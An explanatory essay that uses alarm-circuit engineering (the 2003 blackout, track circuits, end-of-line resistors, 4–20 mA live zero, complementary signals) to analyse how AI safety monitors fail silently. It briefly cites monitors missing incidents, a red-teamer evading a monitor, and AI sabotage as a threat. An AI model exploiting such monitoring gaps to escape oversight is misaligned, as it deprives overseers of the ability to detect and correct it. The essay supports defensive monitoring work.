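# Normally closed alarm circuits and complementary signals as a model for detecting silent failures in AI monitoring

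## Why can a broken monitor look like a clean pass?

Companies that run large AI systems usually add monitors, which inspect a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and judge whether each item is acceptable. A monitor may be a small classifier, a second language model or a list of rules. Many monitors send a message only when they flag something, so a monitor that has stopped working is as silent as one with nothing to flag. Alarm engineers addressed this problem long before AI by using circuits in which a broken wire triggers the alarm, and paired signals that must always have opposite values. Both techniques have plausible counterparts in AI monitoring, though software can fail in ways that wires don't.

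### The blackout of 14 August 2003

A power failure in North America shows how the problem looks to an operator. On 14 August 2003, a few minutes after 16:00 Eastern time, the grid failed across parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Much of the trouble had built up that afternoon on the Ohio lines of a utility called FirstEnergy. The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), reconstructs the afternoon almost minute by minute.

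FirstEnergy's operators monitored their grid with an energy management system, software that collects readings from substations and sounds an alarm when, say, a line trips or a voltage leaves its limits. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its buffers. Nothing on the operators' screens showed this. At 14:41 the server hosting the program failed, and the system moved the stalled program to a backup server, which failed at 14:54.

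The first of three high-voltage lines hit a tree and tripped at 15:05:41. At 15:08 FirstEnergy's technicians finished restarting the main server. The startup diagnostics showed that the computer and all the expected processes were running, but the alarm program was still frozen. At 15:19 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to confirm that a line the two companies shared had tripped earlier in the afternoon. FirstEnergy's operator answered that the control room had received no trouble or alarms and so saw no problem. The second line tripped at 15:32 and the third at 15:41. An operator did not tell the technicians that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm.

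The failing servers had automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the control room. The pages were about the computers, not the alarms. The rest of the management system mostly kept collecting valid readings and passing them to neighbouring utilities, but the readings no longer triggered alarms. While both servers were down, some of the control room's chart recorders kept scrolling paper with their pens stuck at the last valid measurement. The Task Force also points out that engineers can set up an alarm system to signal its own failure. FirstEnergy's system had no such function, although staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before.

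The frozen program explains why the operators spent over an hour discounting callers who were correct, but it did not cause the blackout by itself. NERC set reliability standards for the North American grid, and its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an account of the causes. The report attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. That seems right, because somebody had let the trees grow too close to the power lines.

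### Clean pass and silent failure

A monitor gives a clean pass when it has examined an item and found nothing wrong. A silent failure is a breakdown of the monitor that looks the same as a clean pass. At 15:19, FirstEnergy's operator mistook a silent failure on the screen for a clean pass.

Researchers on AI reliability have used similar ideas. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied failures in a personal-assistant agent that ran continuously for months. The paper borrows the term "differential observability" from cloud-computing research to describe cases where a failure affects the application but the observer designed to notice it misses it. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives a formal version. Let M be any measurement of a system, such as an error rate or a monitor's score. M is blind to a failure if its values during the failure match its normal values within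 some tolerance, and no other signal in use reveals the failure.

Bajaj calls the blindness structural when no function of the available signals could expose the failure, and incidental when some function could but nobody has deployed it. FirstEnergy's blindness looks incidental because the readings were still arriving, and a simple check on how long ago the alarm program last finished processing an event would have caught the stall within minutes. Bajaj's definition also covers a working monitor that examines a dangerous item and scores it as harmless, which is not a silent failure and has different remedies.

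### The stages of a monitoring pipeline

AI monitors now run at large scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports misalignment monitoring whenever the model uses tools while serving customers. An Anthropic risk report from April 2026 describes a pipeline that reads records of staff use of Claude after the fact.

An item generally passes through eight stages: capture, routing, prompt or feature construction, the model call, parsing, the threshold, the alert, and the human reader. In an invented example, a coding agent issues a command to delete a company's backups. The monitor is a second language model that scores each action for danger from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more triggers an alert.

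The first step is *capture*, in which logging code copies the agent's command and sends the copy to the monitoring system. If a team starts using a new agent tool without installing the logging code in it, the monitoring system receives nothing from that tool and flags nothing.

*Routing* determines whether a monitor gets the item, and which one. Running a large model over everything is expensive, so companies sample. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the action-taking traffic from the most common agent tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's later report, lists the same rates and a bottom tier of 0.02%, applied inconsistently. When only one item in 5,000 is sampled, it is hard to notice that sampling has stopped.

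Companies also save money with cascades, in which a cheap screen checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious items to a stronger classifier. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models, describes such a design for Claude. A linear probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activations, screens everything and escalates what it flags. If the probe stops flagging, the stronger classifier receives no input and sits idle, even though it still works.

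In *prompt construction*, a program inserts the command into a template with instructions for the judging model. (A classifier that works on numbers needs *feature construction* instead, which turns the item into numbers.) If someone renames a field, the template may insert an empty string where the command should be. The judging model then correctly scores the blank as harmless.

The *model call* sends the finished prompt to the model and waits for a reply. It can fail because the request times out, an access key expires, or the provider imposes a rate limit. If the code catches the error and lets the item continue, it fails open, meaning that items go through when the monitor gives no verdict. A call can also go wrong while appearing to succeed. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in software that connects applications to language models, describes an intermediary program that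 drops a crucial user message from the conversation but still returns a well-formed answer, and the web layer records "200 OK", the standard code for success.

*Parsing* extracts the score from the reply. If the judge writes "nine" where the parser expects a digit, the parser finds no number and the score defaults to 0. The program then compares the score with a *threshold* of 7. If an update to the judging model changes its scale to 0 to 1 and nobody changes the threshold, no command's score will reach it.

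The *alert* carries the flag to a person, often after further filtering. A second stage in Anthropic's pipeline removes 95% of the flags from one of its monitors, and the company's researchers read about 50 agent runs a week. An alert can go unseen because it was sent to an archived chat channel. The *human reader* is the last stage and may dismiss an alert that does arrive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers had approved some flawed training environments after dismissing the automated monitors' flags as false positives.

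All these breaks look the same to the reader because each one produces silence. If we ignore false alarms, a person learns of the delete command only if all eight stages work and the command is a violation. These nine yes-or-no conditions have 512 possible combinations, and only one produces an alarm. The other 511 produce silence, but only one of them is the clean pass the reader has in mind, where all eight stages work and the command is harmless.

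Checking a single stage can miss the break, because every stage after it may be working, as FirstEnergy's restarted server was. Wu concludes that until somebody validates a detector, nobody can distinguish it from one that checks nothing.

### What ten silent days show

Silence is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. The calculation starts with a prior, which is the probability, before considering the silence, that the monitor is dead. If each of the eight stages works on 99.9% of days and the stages fail independently, all eight work on about 99.2% of days, so a prior of 1% is plausible.

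Suppose a live monitor raises λ alarms a day on average, at random and independent times. The probability that it raises none in t days is then e^(−λt). A dead monitor raises none with certainty. With p for the prior, the probability that the monitor is dead after t silent days is

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−λt)).

If p = 0.01 and a working monitor raises one alarm every two days, then λ = 0.5. Over ten days, e^(−5) is about 0.0067, and the formula gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0067), or about 60%, so a broken monitor is now the more likely explanation for the silence. If a working monitor raises only one alarm in a hundred days, then λ = 0.01 and e^(−0.1) is about 0.905, so ten days without an alarm raise the probability of a broken monitor only from 1% to about 1.1%.

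| Alarms per day from a live monitor | Probability it is dead after 10 silent days | Silent days until death is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 46 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 460 |

The 1.1% is only slightly above the prior, though it can easily be mistaken for reassurance. An operator who began with a prior of 20% would still be at about 22%. Silence is least informative where alarms are rarest, and alarms are likely to be rarest on monitors for the gravest and least common events, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon or an AI system sabotaging its developer.

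Silence from a real monitor is usually harder to interpret than the formula suggests. Alarms tend to cluster, so a healthy monitor has long gaps more often than the formula predicts, which makes a gap weaker evidence of failure. A new monitor also has no track record from which to estimate λ. False alarms help, because the more often alarms arrive, the stronger the evidence from a gap. If 50 flagged runs a week reached a team at random times, one empty day would raise the probability of a failure from 1% to about 93%. But that figure applies to the pipeline as a whole. If one thinly sampled route fails while the others keep working, the weekly count drops too little for anyone to notice, so the calculation has to use each route's own alarm rate.

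### A dead monitor and a missed detection

A monitor can also stay quiet because it examined a dangerous item and misjudged it, which is a missed detection. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on synthetic samples of reasoning from a model playing a misaligned character, and the monitor flagged 72% of them and missed the other 28%. The monitoring system also, in effect, missed two real incidents in which a Claude model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage, which concentrates on the highest-risk kinds of behaviour, probably filtered them out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a different kind of failure, in which the classifiers did not run on that traffic at all for eleven months.

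If a monitor catches 72% of violations and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about three in a million, whereas a dead monitor misses all ten. Anthropic's case for its after-the-fact monitoring relies on the assumption that a model that misbehaved would probably do so more than once, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. That reasoning holds for a monitor with mediocre accuracy but not for a dead one.

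Independence is an optimistic assumption. When a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the same pipeline, the best strategy got past the monitor nearly every time. Against that strategy the monitor was little better than a broken one, although it still flagged other attacks.

One workable way to sort the cases is by whether any item could have raised an alarm. The monitor with its threshold stuck at 7 on a scale that ends at 1 could never raise one, so it counts as dead however accurate its model is. The monitor in the METR exercise could raise alarms but missed some items it should have caught. Better training data or a lower threshold may fix that kind of gap, but neither helps a monitor whose prompts arrive blank.

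## How does a normally closed circuit turn a broken wire into an alarm?

In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic railway signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, that could fail silently, as an AI monitor can. A train's wheels pressed a lever beside the track, which closed an electric circuit, and the current set the signal to danger. A second lever further along reset the signal once the train had passed. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), which draws on Robinson's account, reports that the signal soon worked perfectly and satisfied the railway. Robinson still looked for weak points and found three.

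If a train broke in two, the front half would reset the signal to ALL CLEAR on its way out while the rear half was still on the line. A train that came in from a siding would never press the first lever. If a wire broke or the battery failed, the signal would show ALL CLEAR to every train.

### Robinson's track circuit

Robinson decided that gravity should move the signal to danger and electric current should hold it at safety. He also wanted every pair of wheels in a train to control the signal from anywhere on the section of track the signal guarded. He achieved both by sending the current through the rails, and received a US patent for the idea on 20 August 1872.

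The design divides the track into sections of about a mile, electrically insulated from each other. A battery at one end of the section and an electromagnet at the other each connect to both rails. While the section is empty, current runs along one rail, through the magnet and back along the other rail. In the patent *Improvement in electric-signaling apparatus for railroads* (Google Patents), the magnet pulls on a lever that keeps a signal disc out of sight. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path than the magnet's coil. The magnet releases the lever, and a counterweight swings the disc into view.

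A broken wire, a dead battery or a missing rail also cuts off the magnet's current, so each sets the signal to danger just as a train would. Robinson demonstrated this near Boston in June 1876 for Dom Pedro II, the emperor of Brazil. When a rail was removed, the signal went to danger almost at once and stayed there until the rail was back in place.

The same patent describes a signal for track switches that lacks this protection. When a switch is in the wrong position, current reaches the magnet, which brings the disc into view. A dead battery would leave the disc hidden. By 1873 Robinson was still using a battery, rails and a magnet, but he had reversed the wiring so that current indicated safety and a misplaced switch cut it off from the magnet.

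*Part 236* of the eCFR, the online US federal regulations, requires the "closed circuit principle" for nearly all control circuits that affect train safety. Under its definition, the circuit normally carries current, and losing that current puts whatever the circuit controls into its most restrictive condition.

Robinson overstated the case in an 1874 circular that called it impossible for the signal to show safety when danger was present. The federal rules account for stray current that keeps the circuit energised past a broken rail, and for sand, rust or grease that prevents the wheels from connecting the rails. In 2009 a spurious signal prevented the detection of a stopped train near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., and another train ran into it. Errors in the safe direction can also disrupt service. Rust at the rail joints could block Robinson's weak current and stop traffic on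 an empty line, so he designed a wire bond to carry the current across each joint.

### Normally open and normally closed loops

In a simple burglar alarm, a pair of wires runs from a control panel to a switch contact on a window. In a normally open loop, the contact is open while the window is shut, so no current flows. Opening the window closes the contact, and the panel sounds a siren when it detects current. In a normally closed loop, the contact is closed while the window is shut, so current flows all the time. Opening the window stops the current, and the panel then sounds the siren.

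Switch manufacturers and alarm engineers use the word "normally" differently. *Understanding the "Normal" Status of a Process Switch*, a textbook chapter, defines a switch's normal status as its position when nothing is acting on it. Its example is a switch that lights a warning lamp if the coolant in a pipe stops flowing. The manufacturer calls the switch normally closed because its contacts are closed when there is no flow. In a running plant, the flowing coolant holds the contacts open, so the lamp's circuit carries no current while all is well. An alarm engineer would therefore call the circuit normally open, even though its switch is sold as normally closed. If a wire in this circuit broke, the lamp would stay dark when the coolant stopped.

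For catching a broken wire, only the state of the circuit matters. The table compares the two kinds of loop under five events.

| Event | Normally open loop | Normally closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens the window | Alarm | Alarm |
| Someone cuts a wire | Silence | Alarm |
| The loop loses power | Silence | Alarm, if the siren has its own power |
| The two wires touch (a short circuit) | Alarm | Silence |
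| The contact sticks in its no-alarm position | Silence | Silence |

Cutting the wire in a normally open loop changes nothing at the panel, because no current was flowing. If an intruder then opens the window, the contact closes, but the cut wire still blocks the current. In a normally closed loop, the cut stops the current just as opening the window would. All About Circuits' *Fail-safe Design*, a textbook chapter, applies this to a building with four fire-alarm switches. If the switches are normally open and wired side by side, a broken wire at one of them disables it, and without regular tests nobody finds out until someone tries to use it in a fire. The better design connects normally closed switches in a single chain. Current through the chain energises a relay, a switch that an electromagnet operates, and the relay holds the siren's circuit open. Any break in the chain releases the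 relay and sounds the siren. A break in the siren's own wiring would still be silent, because that wiring carries no current until the alarm goes off.

A power failure stops the current in the loop, just as a cut wire does, but the siren can't sound if it draws on the same supply. The US National Fire Protection Association's *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics* describes the usual remedy, a battery that can run the entire system for 24 hours on standby and then for five minutes in alarm.

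The normally closed loop handles a short circuit worse than the normally open loop does. Two touching wires on the normally open loop conduct just as a closed contact would and cause a false alarm. On the normally closed loop, the current crosses at the short and returns to the panel without reaching the window. The panel still detects a normal current, and an intruder can open the window without interrupting it.

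Neither loop detects a stuck contact. Instrumentation Tools' *Failsafe Wiring Practices* makes the same point about a fail-safe alarm for liquid levels, where the remaining dangers are relay contacts that fuse together and level switches that don't respond when the level changes. Current flowing through a closed contact doesn't show that the contact can still open, so somebody has to open the window to test it.

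The case for normally closed loops therefore depends on which faults are common. According to All About Circuits, breaks in a circuit, such as broken wires, blown fuses and open relay coils, are the most likely type of failure. This is a good reason to use a closed loop to guard against accidents, but a weaker reason to use one against a burglar, who can short the wires instead of cutting them.

### End-of-line resistors

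A panel that checks only whether current is flowing can't distinguish a healthy closed loop from a shorted one. An end-of-line resistor solves this by adding a known resistance at the far end of the loop. The panel applies a voltage and calculates the loop's resistance from the current. A manual on ManualsLib for a DSC burglar-alarm panel specifies a 5,600-ohm resistor. When the window is shut and the wires are intact, current passes through the resistor and the panel measures 5,600 ohms. If the wires touch, the current bypasses the resistor and the reading falls to 0. If a wire breaks or the contact opens, no current can return and the resistance is infinite. The panel treats either reading as a violation.

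With one resistor, the panel can detect a short circuit, but a cut wire and an opened window still both give an infinite reading. To distinguish them, the installer connects a second resistor across the contact, so that current can flow around the contact when it opens. While the contact is closed, nearly all the current flows through it, and the panel measures only the first resistor. When the contact opens, the current has to pass through both 5,600-ohm resistors, for a total of 11,200 ohms. Another DSC manual on ManualsLib lists the four readings and the panel's label for each.

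| Loop resistance | Physical state | Panel's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms | Wires shorted | Fault |
| 5,600 ohms | Contact closed | Secure |
| 11,200 ohms | Contact open | Violated |
| Infinite | Wire broken | Tamper |

Resistor values vary by manufacturer. Verkada's *Supervised Wiring* uses 1,000-ohm resistors, so the circuit measures 1,000 ohms when the window is shut and 2,000 ohms when it is open. The panel reports either a short or a cut as "trouble", a fault signal distinct from the alarm.

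The resistor can reveal a short in the cable only if it sits at the far end of the loop. Suppose an installer puts the single 5,600-ohm resistor inside the panel because it is easier to reach. If the cable then shorts, the current still passes through the resistor. The short adds no resistance, so the panel still measures 5,600 ohms and shows the loop as secure, even though the window has no protection. Security Sales & Integration's *Going to the End of the Line Is Good?* (2003) says installers do this too often. Fitting resistors at the contacts takes more labour, and the article found them there mostly in commercial buildings and rarely in homes.

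Two resistors still don't reveal a stuck contact, because the panel measures 5,600 ohms whether the window is open or shut. A skilled intruder could also cut the cable and connect a matching resistor to the panel's side. The panel would measure wrong values during the swap, but afterwards it would measure the normal resistance even if someone opened the window.

### Why fire alarms use normally open detectors

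A plain closed loop reports a cut wire as an emergency, and this false alarm can do harm. All About Circuits gives an example from electricity grids, where a protective relay signals a large circuit breaker to disconnect a line carrying too much current. If the wiring between them followed the closed-circuit principle, a broken control wire would disconnect the line at once and could black out hospitals and water plants. Engineers have generally chosen the opposite design, in which the relay sends current to trip the breaker and a broken wire goes unnoticed until the breaker needs to open. All About Circuits describes this design as better than the alternative, though not ideal.

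Those engineers were choosing between a silent failure and a needless blackout because the broken wire had only two possible effects. A separate fault signal offers a third. Fire alarms have used one for a long time, and NFPA defines the two signals by what is wrong. An alarm means an immediate threat to life, property or the organisation's mission. A trouble signal, the fire trade's name for a fault signal, means that something is wrong with the fire alarm system itself. (A third signal, called supervisory, covers other equipment that the panel monitors, such as a closed sprinkler valve.)

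In a conventional fire alarm, two wires run from the panel past every detector in a zone to a resistor at the end. A small current flows through the resistor all the time. Each detector has a normally open contact between the two wires. When a detector senses fire, its contact closes and shorts the wires together, the current jumps, and the panel raises the alarm. When a wire breaks, the current stops, and the panel shows trouble. The panel can detect the break because the line carries current while all is well, even though the detectors are normally open.

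One practical advantage is that part of the circuit can keep working after a break. *Initiating Circuit Faults*, a page from a repair manual, explains that detectors between the panel and the break may still work, while those beyond it cannot. With normally closed detectors in a single chain, one break would put the entire chain into alarm, and a real fire would change nothing at the panel until someone repaired the break. The resistor also helps with the repair. A technician disconnects the circuit from the panel, goes to its midpoint and measures the resistance towards the far end. An infinite reading means the break lies further on, and a reading near the resistor's value means it lies back towards the panel. Each repetition halves the length of circuit left to search.

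The drawback is that a short circuit causes a false fire alarm, because the panel can't distinguish two touching wires from a detector that has closed its contact. This probably also explains why the DSC manuals forbid double resistors on fire zones. A panel set up for two resistors labels a short as a fault, but a conventional fire detector signals a fire by creating a short.

NASA's *Fail-Safe Fire Detection System* (1974) describes an aircraft engine fire detector that uses a constant current instead of occasional tests. The commercial detector it replaced had a test button. If vibration broke a connection while the engine was running, nobody would know until someone next pressed the button. In NASA's version, a current through the detector keeps two relays energised. Fire makes a salt inside the detector conduct, which releases one relay and sounds the alarm. A broken connection releases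 the other relay and turns on a yellow trouble light.

Newer fire alarms replace the steady current with messages. NFPA describes "addressable" detectors, each with its own identification number. When the panel polls them, each replies with its number and its status, which is usually "normal". Of all the alarm circuits, this is the closest to software, because a healthy detector has to reply to each poll and the panel can detect when a dead one doesn't.

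### Live zero

Many industrial sensors send a measurement instead of a yes or no, often as an electric current. Fend (2020), in *Baumer Guideline for Analog Sensor Interfaces*, compares two ways of doing this. On a scale from 0 to 20 milliamperes (mA), a measurement of zero means that no current flows, so a pressure of zero looks the same as a broken wire. Process plants hardly use that scale today. On the common scale from 4 to 20 mA, a measurement of zero produces a current of 4 mA, which engineers call a live zero. A sensor for pressures p from 0 to 400 millibars sends a current, in mA, of

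I = 4 + 16 · (p / 400).

A pressure of 200 millibars therefore gives 12 mA, and no working sensor ever gives 0.

NAMUR, an international association of companies that use automation in the process industries, set out which currents indicate a failure in a recommendation called NE 43. Fend gives these bands:

| Current | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3.6 mA or less | Failure |
| Between 3.6 and 3.8 mA | Safety margin, which sensors should not use |
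| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Measurement |
| Between 20.5 and 21 mA | Safety margin, which sensors should not use |
| 21 mA or more | Failure |

Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* lists the same limits from the 2003 edition. In *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), NAMUR announced a new edition that adds a safety margin for signal detection in control systems and covers how devices behave during startup.

The measurement band is slightly wider than 4 to 20 mA, so a pressure a little outside the range doesn't count as a fault. On the 400-millibar sensor, 3.8 mA corresponds to −5 millibars and 20.5 mA to 412.5. A sensor can also use the failure bands to report its own problems over the same two wires. For example, it can send 3.6 mA if it fails a self-test or if its supply voltage is too low. A current of exactly 0 indicates a wiring fault, such as a break.

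Live zero catches a missing signal much better than a wrong one. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety Doesn't End at the Field Instrument* points out that a receiver can interpret any current between 4 and 20 mA as a measurement. A faulty sensor that always sends 12 mA will report 200 millibars until somebody compares it with another gauge.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006) describes a more dangerous case. A controller regulates the temperature of a heat exchanger that is hazardous if it overheats, using a sensor whose signal rises with temperature. If the signal gradually fades, the controller responds as if the exchanger were getting cold and adds heat. The high-temperature alarm stays silent because the signal it depends on is low. A low-signal alarm would catch a sudden loss of signal but not a slow one.

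LANL's general remedy is to reverse the signal so that it falls as the temperature rises. A fading signal then looks like overheating, and the controller reduces the heat. Robinson had made the same choice when he let gravity pull his signal to the danger position. Reversing the signal doesn't work with every component. A thermistor's resistance already falls as it warms, but a short circuit looks like heat and a broken wire looks like cold, so one of the two faults always causes an error in the dangerous direction.

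### Four properties that do the work

The first property is that a working system has to keep producing the healthy state. By the day of the emperor's visit, the battery near Boston had supplied current for 180 days with only a little added water, and the signal would have gone to danger on any day the current stopped. This works because electrical breakdowns usually remove current from a circuit. Where a fault can supply current, as stray electricity in the ground can on a railway, a failed circuit may look healthy.

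The signal also has to cross the whole path, because a current tests only the parts it flows through. A resistor in the panel leaves the cable untested, and even a resistor at the window leaves the siren untested. FirstEnergy's startup diagnostics had a similar gap, because they did not test whether the alarm program was working.

*Few values should count as healthy*, so that a fault is unlikely to produce one by accident. The two-resistor loop has a single healthy value, 5,600 ohms, with some allowance for the wire and the resistor's tolerance. A live-zero loop has to accept every current from 3.8 to 20.5 mA. If a fault left the current at a random level between 0 and 22 mA, the reading would count as healthy about 76% of the time. Some designs accept a smaller share of the possible signals by adding a second wire that must always carry the opposite signal to the first.

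Finally, *a fault should look different from an alarm*. On a plain closed loop, a loose connection may sound the siren every windy night, giving the owner a good reason to switch the system off. If the panel shows a fault instead, it can react to the slightest break, because the response is a repair rather than an evacuation. However, when a connection breaks in NASA's engine detector, the system turns on the yellow light and locks out the fire alarm for that zone, which has no fire detection until a technician repairs the connection.

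## How do complementary signals expose faults that one signal hides?

A guard door on a factory machine often has a safety switch that stops the machine when the door opens. With a single normally closed contact, a broken wire stops the machine, but a fused contact or a short to the power supply lets it keep running after the door opens. Some safety switches therefore contain a second contact that does the opposite of the first. The two contacts produce a complementary pair of signals, which must always have opposite values, so equal values reveal a fault.

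### One switch with two contacts

A wire counts as 1 if it brings voltage to the controller and 0 if it doesn't. While the door is shut, contact A is closed and contact B is open. The same moving part operates both, so opening the door opens A and closes B. IDEC, which makes safety controllers, calls this arrangement "antivalent". *SF_Antivalent* (2017), a manual page for ABB's safety controllers, also lists the names "complementary" and "non-equivalent".

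| A | B | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Door shut, machine may run |
| 0 | 1 | Door open, machine must stop |
| 0 | 0 | Fault, machine must stop |
| 1 | 1 | Fault, machine must stop |

Suppose A's wire touches the supply and is stuck at 1. While the door is shut, the controller reads 10, as it should. When someone opens the door, B changes to 1, the controller reads 11, and the machine stops. With contact A alone, the machine would have kept running. If A's wire breaks instead, A is stuck at 0, and the controller reads 00 while the door is still shut. A fault in B also shows up while the door is shut if B is stuck at 1, but only when the door next opens if B is stuck at 0. The pair exposes all four faults, but two stay hidden until someone opens the door.

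If the supply that feeds both contacts fails, the controller reads 00. With a single normally closed contact, the same failure would also stop the machine, but the controller would report an open door, and a technician might waste time inspecting the door. If the two signal wires touch, the closed contact puts voltage on both, and the controller reads 11 whether the door is open or closed.

Some switches have two identical contacts instead, both closed while the door is shut. Their signals must always agree, and the controller reports a fault when they differ. This catches a single stuck wire, but it misses faults that drive both wires to the same value.

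| Fault | Two identical contacts | Complementary contacts |
|---|---|---|
| One wire stuck at 1 | Fault when the door opens | A: fault when the door opens. B: fault while the door is shut |
| Supply to both contacts lost | 00, read as "door open" | 00, fault |
| Signal wires touch each other | No visible change | 11, fault |
| Both wires touch the supply | 11, read as "door shut" | 11, fault |

The fault in the last row is immediately dangerous. If a forklift crushes the cable and presses both signal wires against the supply wire, the identical pair indicates a shut door even when the door is open. The fault in the third row becomes dangerous only if a second fault follows. Two identical contacts whose wires touch still give correct readings, but if one contact later fuses, it will put voltage on both wires, and the second contact will no longer provide any protection.

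Both designs accept two of the four possible readings, but common faults rarely turn one of the complementary pair's valid readings into the other. Tamir and Sequin (1984) explain why for wires on a chip in *Design and Application of Self-Testing Comparators Implemented with MOS PLA's*, and the argument carries over to a cable. Many faults cause a "unidirectional" error, which changes 0s to 1s or 1s to 0s, but not both at once. Such an error can turn 00 into 11, but it can't turn 10 into 01 because that requires lowering one wire and raising the other.

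### Discrepancy time

Two mechanical contacts don't switch at exactly the same moment. If A opens 20 milliseconds before B closes, a working switch gives 00 for 20 milliseconds every time the door opens. Controllers therefore allow equal values for a short period called the discrepancy time. SEW-Eurodrive's *Discrepancy time monitoring* describes setting this time for each pair of inputs, and the controller registers a fault only if the wrong combination lasts longer.

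With a discrepancy time of 10 milliseconds, the switch in this example would report a fault at every opening, and operators would probably get used to resetting it. If the time were ten seconds, a loose connection that fails for a second at a time would never produce a report. The longer setting does not have to delay the stop. In the ABB design, the output that lets the machine run turns off as soon as either input leaves its "door shut" value, and only the fault report is delayed. So if A is stuck at 1, B's change still stops the machine at once.

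The controller can still start with a fault it has had no chance to detect. PLCnext's *function Antivalent* notes that if the inputs are already steady at 10 when the controller starts, the output turns on without either contact having changed. If A's wire was already stuck at 1, the controller has no evidence of the fault, which can stay hidden for as long as the door stays shut.

### Test pulses on light curtains

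A light curtain guards an opening with a row of light beams. When a hand interrupts a beam, the curtain turns off two outputs wired to the machine's controller. The outputs are identical rather than complementary. According to *Operation*, a chapter of one light-curtain manual, both supply 24 volts while the opening is clear, and the machine must stop if either one turns off. A short to the 24-volt supply is especially dangerous because it holds an output in the state that lets the machine run. The opening may also stay clear for hours, and a fault could go unnoticed for that long if the outputs were tested only when a hand interrupted a beam.

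The curtain tests its own outputs by turning each one off very briefly. According to the *Safety Light Curtain F3SG-SR Series User's Manual*, each pulse lasts about 40 microseconds, though the connected equipment can stretch it to about 100. A circuit in the curtain reads the output back to check that the voltage drops, which shows that the output is working. If a short circuit holds the voltage up, the pulse is missing, and the curtain locks both outputs off. The controller has to ignore gaps this short, or the machine would stop at every test. Even at the shortest test interval in the manual, about 90 milliseconds, the pulses take up about 0.04% of the time.

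The pulses on the two outputs come at different times, which lets the curtain detect a short between the output wires. When output 1 turns off, output 2 is still supplying 24 volts. A short carries that voltage to output 1's wire, so the expected drop never appears and the curtain reports a fault. If the pulses came at the same time, both voltages would drop together, just as they would in a healthy curtain, and the short would go undetected. During the 40 microseconds when output 1 is off, the two outputs should have opposite values, so the normally identical signals are briefly complementary.

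Pulse testing finds a short within a fraction of a second, while a short in the door switch's circuit goes undetected until someone next opens the door. The interval between tests depends on the manufacturer. A SICK manual describes a voltage test and a shut-down test that alternate every 120 milliseconds. Because the sensor runs these tests, SEW-Eurodrive's *Sensors with semiconductor outputs (OSSD, two-channel)* tells engineers to turn off the controller's own check for shorts between wires on those inputs, and adds that the wiring faults detected depend on the sensor. The pulses test only the output circuit and the wiring. If a fault in the curtain's electronics causes blocked beams to register as clear, both outputs stay on and pass every pulse test.

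### Checking the checker

The circuit that compares the two signals can break too. Suppose it reports its result on a single wire, with 0 for "valid" and 1 for "fault". In a healthy machine that wire stays at 0 for years, so if it gets stuck at 0, the failure is silent. The complementary pair is then useless, because the circuit can no longer report a mismatch.

William Carter and Peter Schneider of IBM presented a solution at a computing congress in Edinburgh in 1968. *Morphic Exclusive OR Circuits*, a later IBM patent by Carter, Jessep and Wadia (1972), states the principle that any wire that keeps one value throughout normal operation must be replaced by a pair of wires that each take both values. If the pair alternates between 01 and 10, a stuck wire soon produces 00 or 11. According to the patent, the pair should not be combined into a single wire further along, because that wire would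 again keep one value and nobody could easily tell whether it was stuck.

Douglas Anderson's doctoral thesis turned this into a theory. *General Design Rules for the Construction of m-out-of-n Totally Self-Checking Checkers* (Smith and Metze, 1975) restates its definitions, which all refer to a chosen set of faults, such as any single wire stuck at 0 or 1.

- A circuit is *self-testing* if every fault in the set produces an invalid output for at least one valid input.
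- A circuit is *fault-secure* if no fault in the set ever produces a wrong but valid output for a valid input.
- A circuit with both properties is *totally self-checking*.

A circuit that is only fault-secure can carry a harmless fault undetected for years, until a second fault makes it harmful. If the circuit is only self-testing, the fault will eventually show, but the circuit may give some wrong answers first. Smith and Metze also require a fault-free checker to turn every invalid input into an invalid output, since that is its ordinary job.

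Carter and Schneider's *two-rail checker* combines two complementary pairs, (a0, b0) and (a1, b1), into one. With · for AND and + for OR, its outputs are

c1 = a0·a1 + b0·b1

c0 = a0·b1 + b0·a1.

For a healthy input in which the first pair is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1), c1 = 1·0 + 0·1 = 0 and c0 = 1·1 + 0·0 = 1. The output is 01, which is valid.

Suppose b0 is stuck at 1, so the first pair becomes (1, 1). Then c1 = 1·0 + 1·1 = 1 and c0 = 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. The output is 11, which indicates a fault. The checker catches every invalid pair this way. If a0 and b0 have the same value x, both formulas reduce to x·(a1 + b1), so the two outputs are equal. The outputs are also equal if a1 and b1 have the same value.

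The checker also exposes its own faults. It has four AND gates, one for each product in the formulas, and each of the four valid inputs turns on exactly one of them.

| (a0, b0) | (a1, b1) | Gate that turns on | Output c1 c0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | a0·a1 | 10 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | b0·b1 | 10 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | a0·b1 | 01 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | b0·a1 | 01 |

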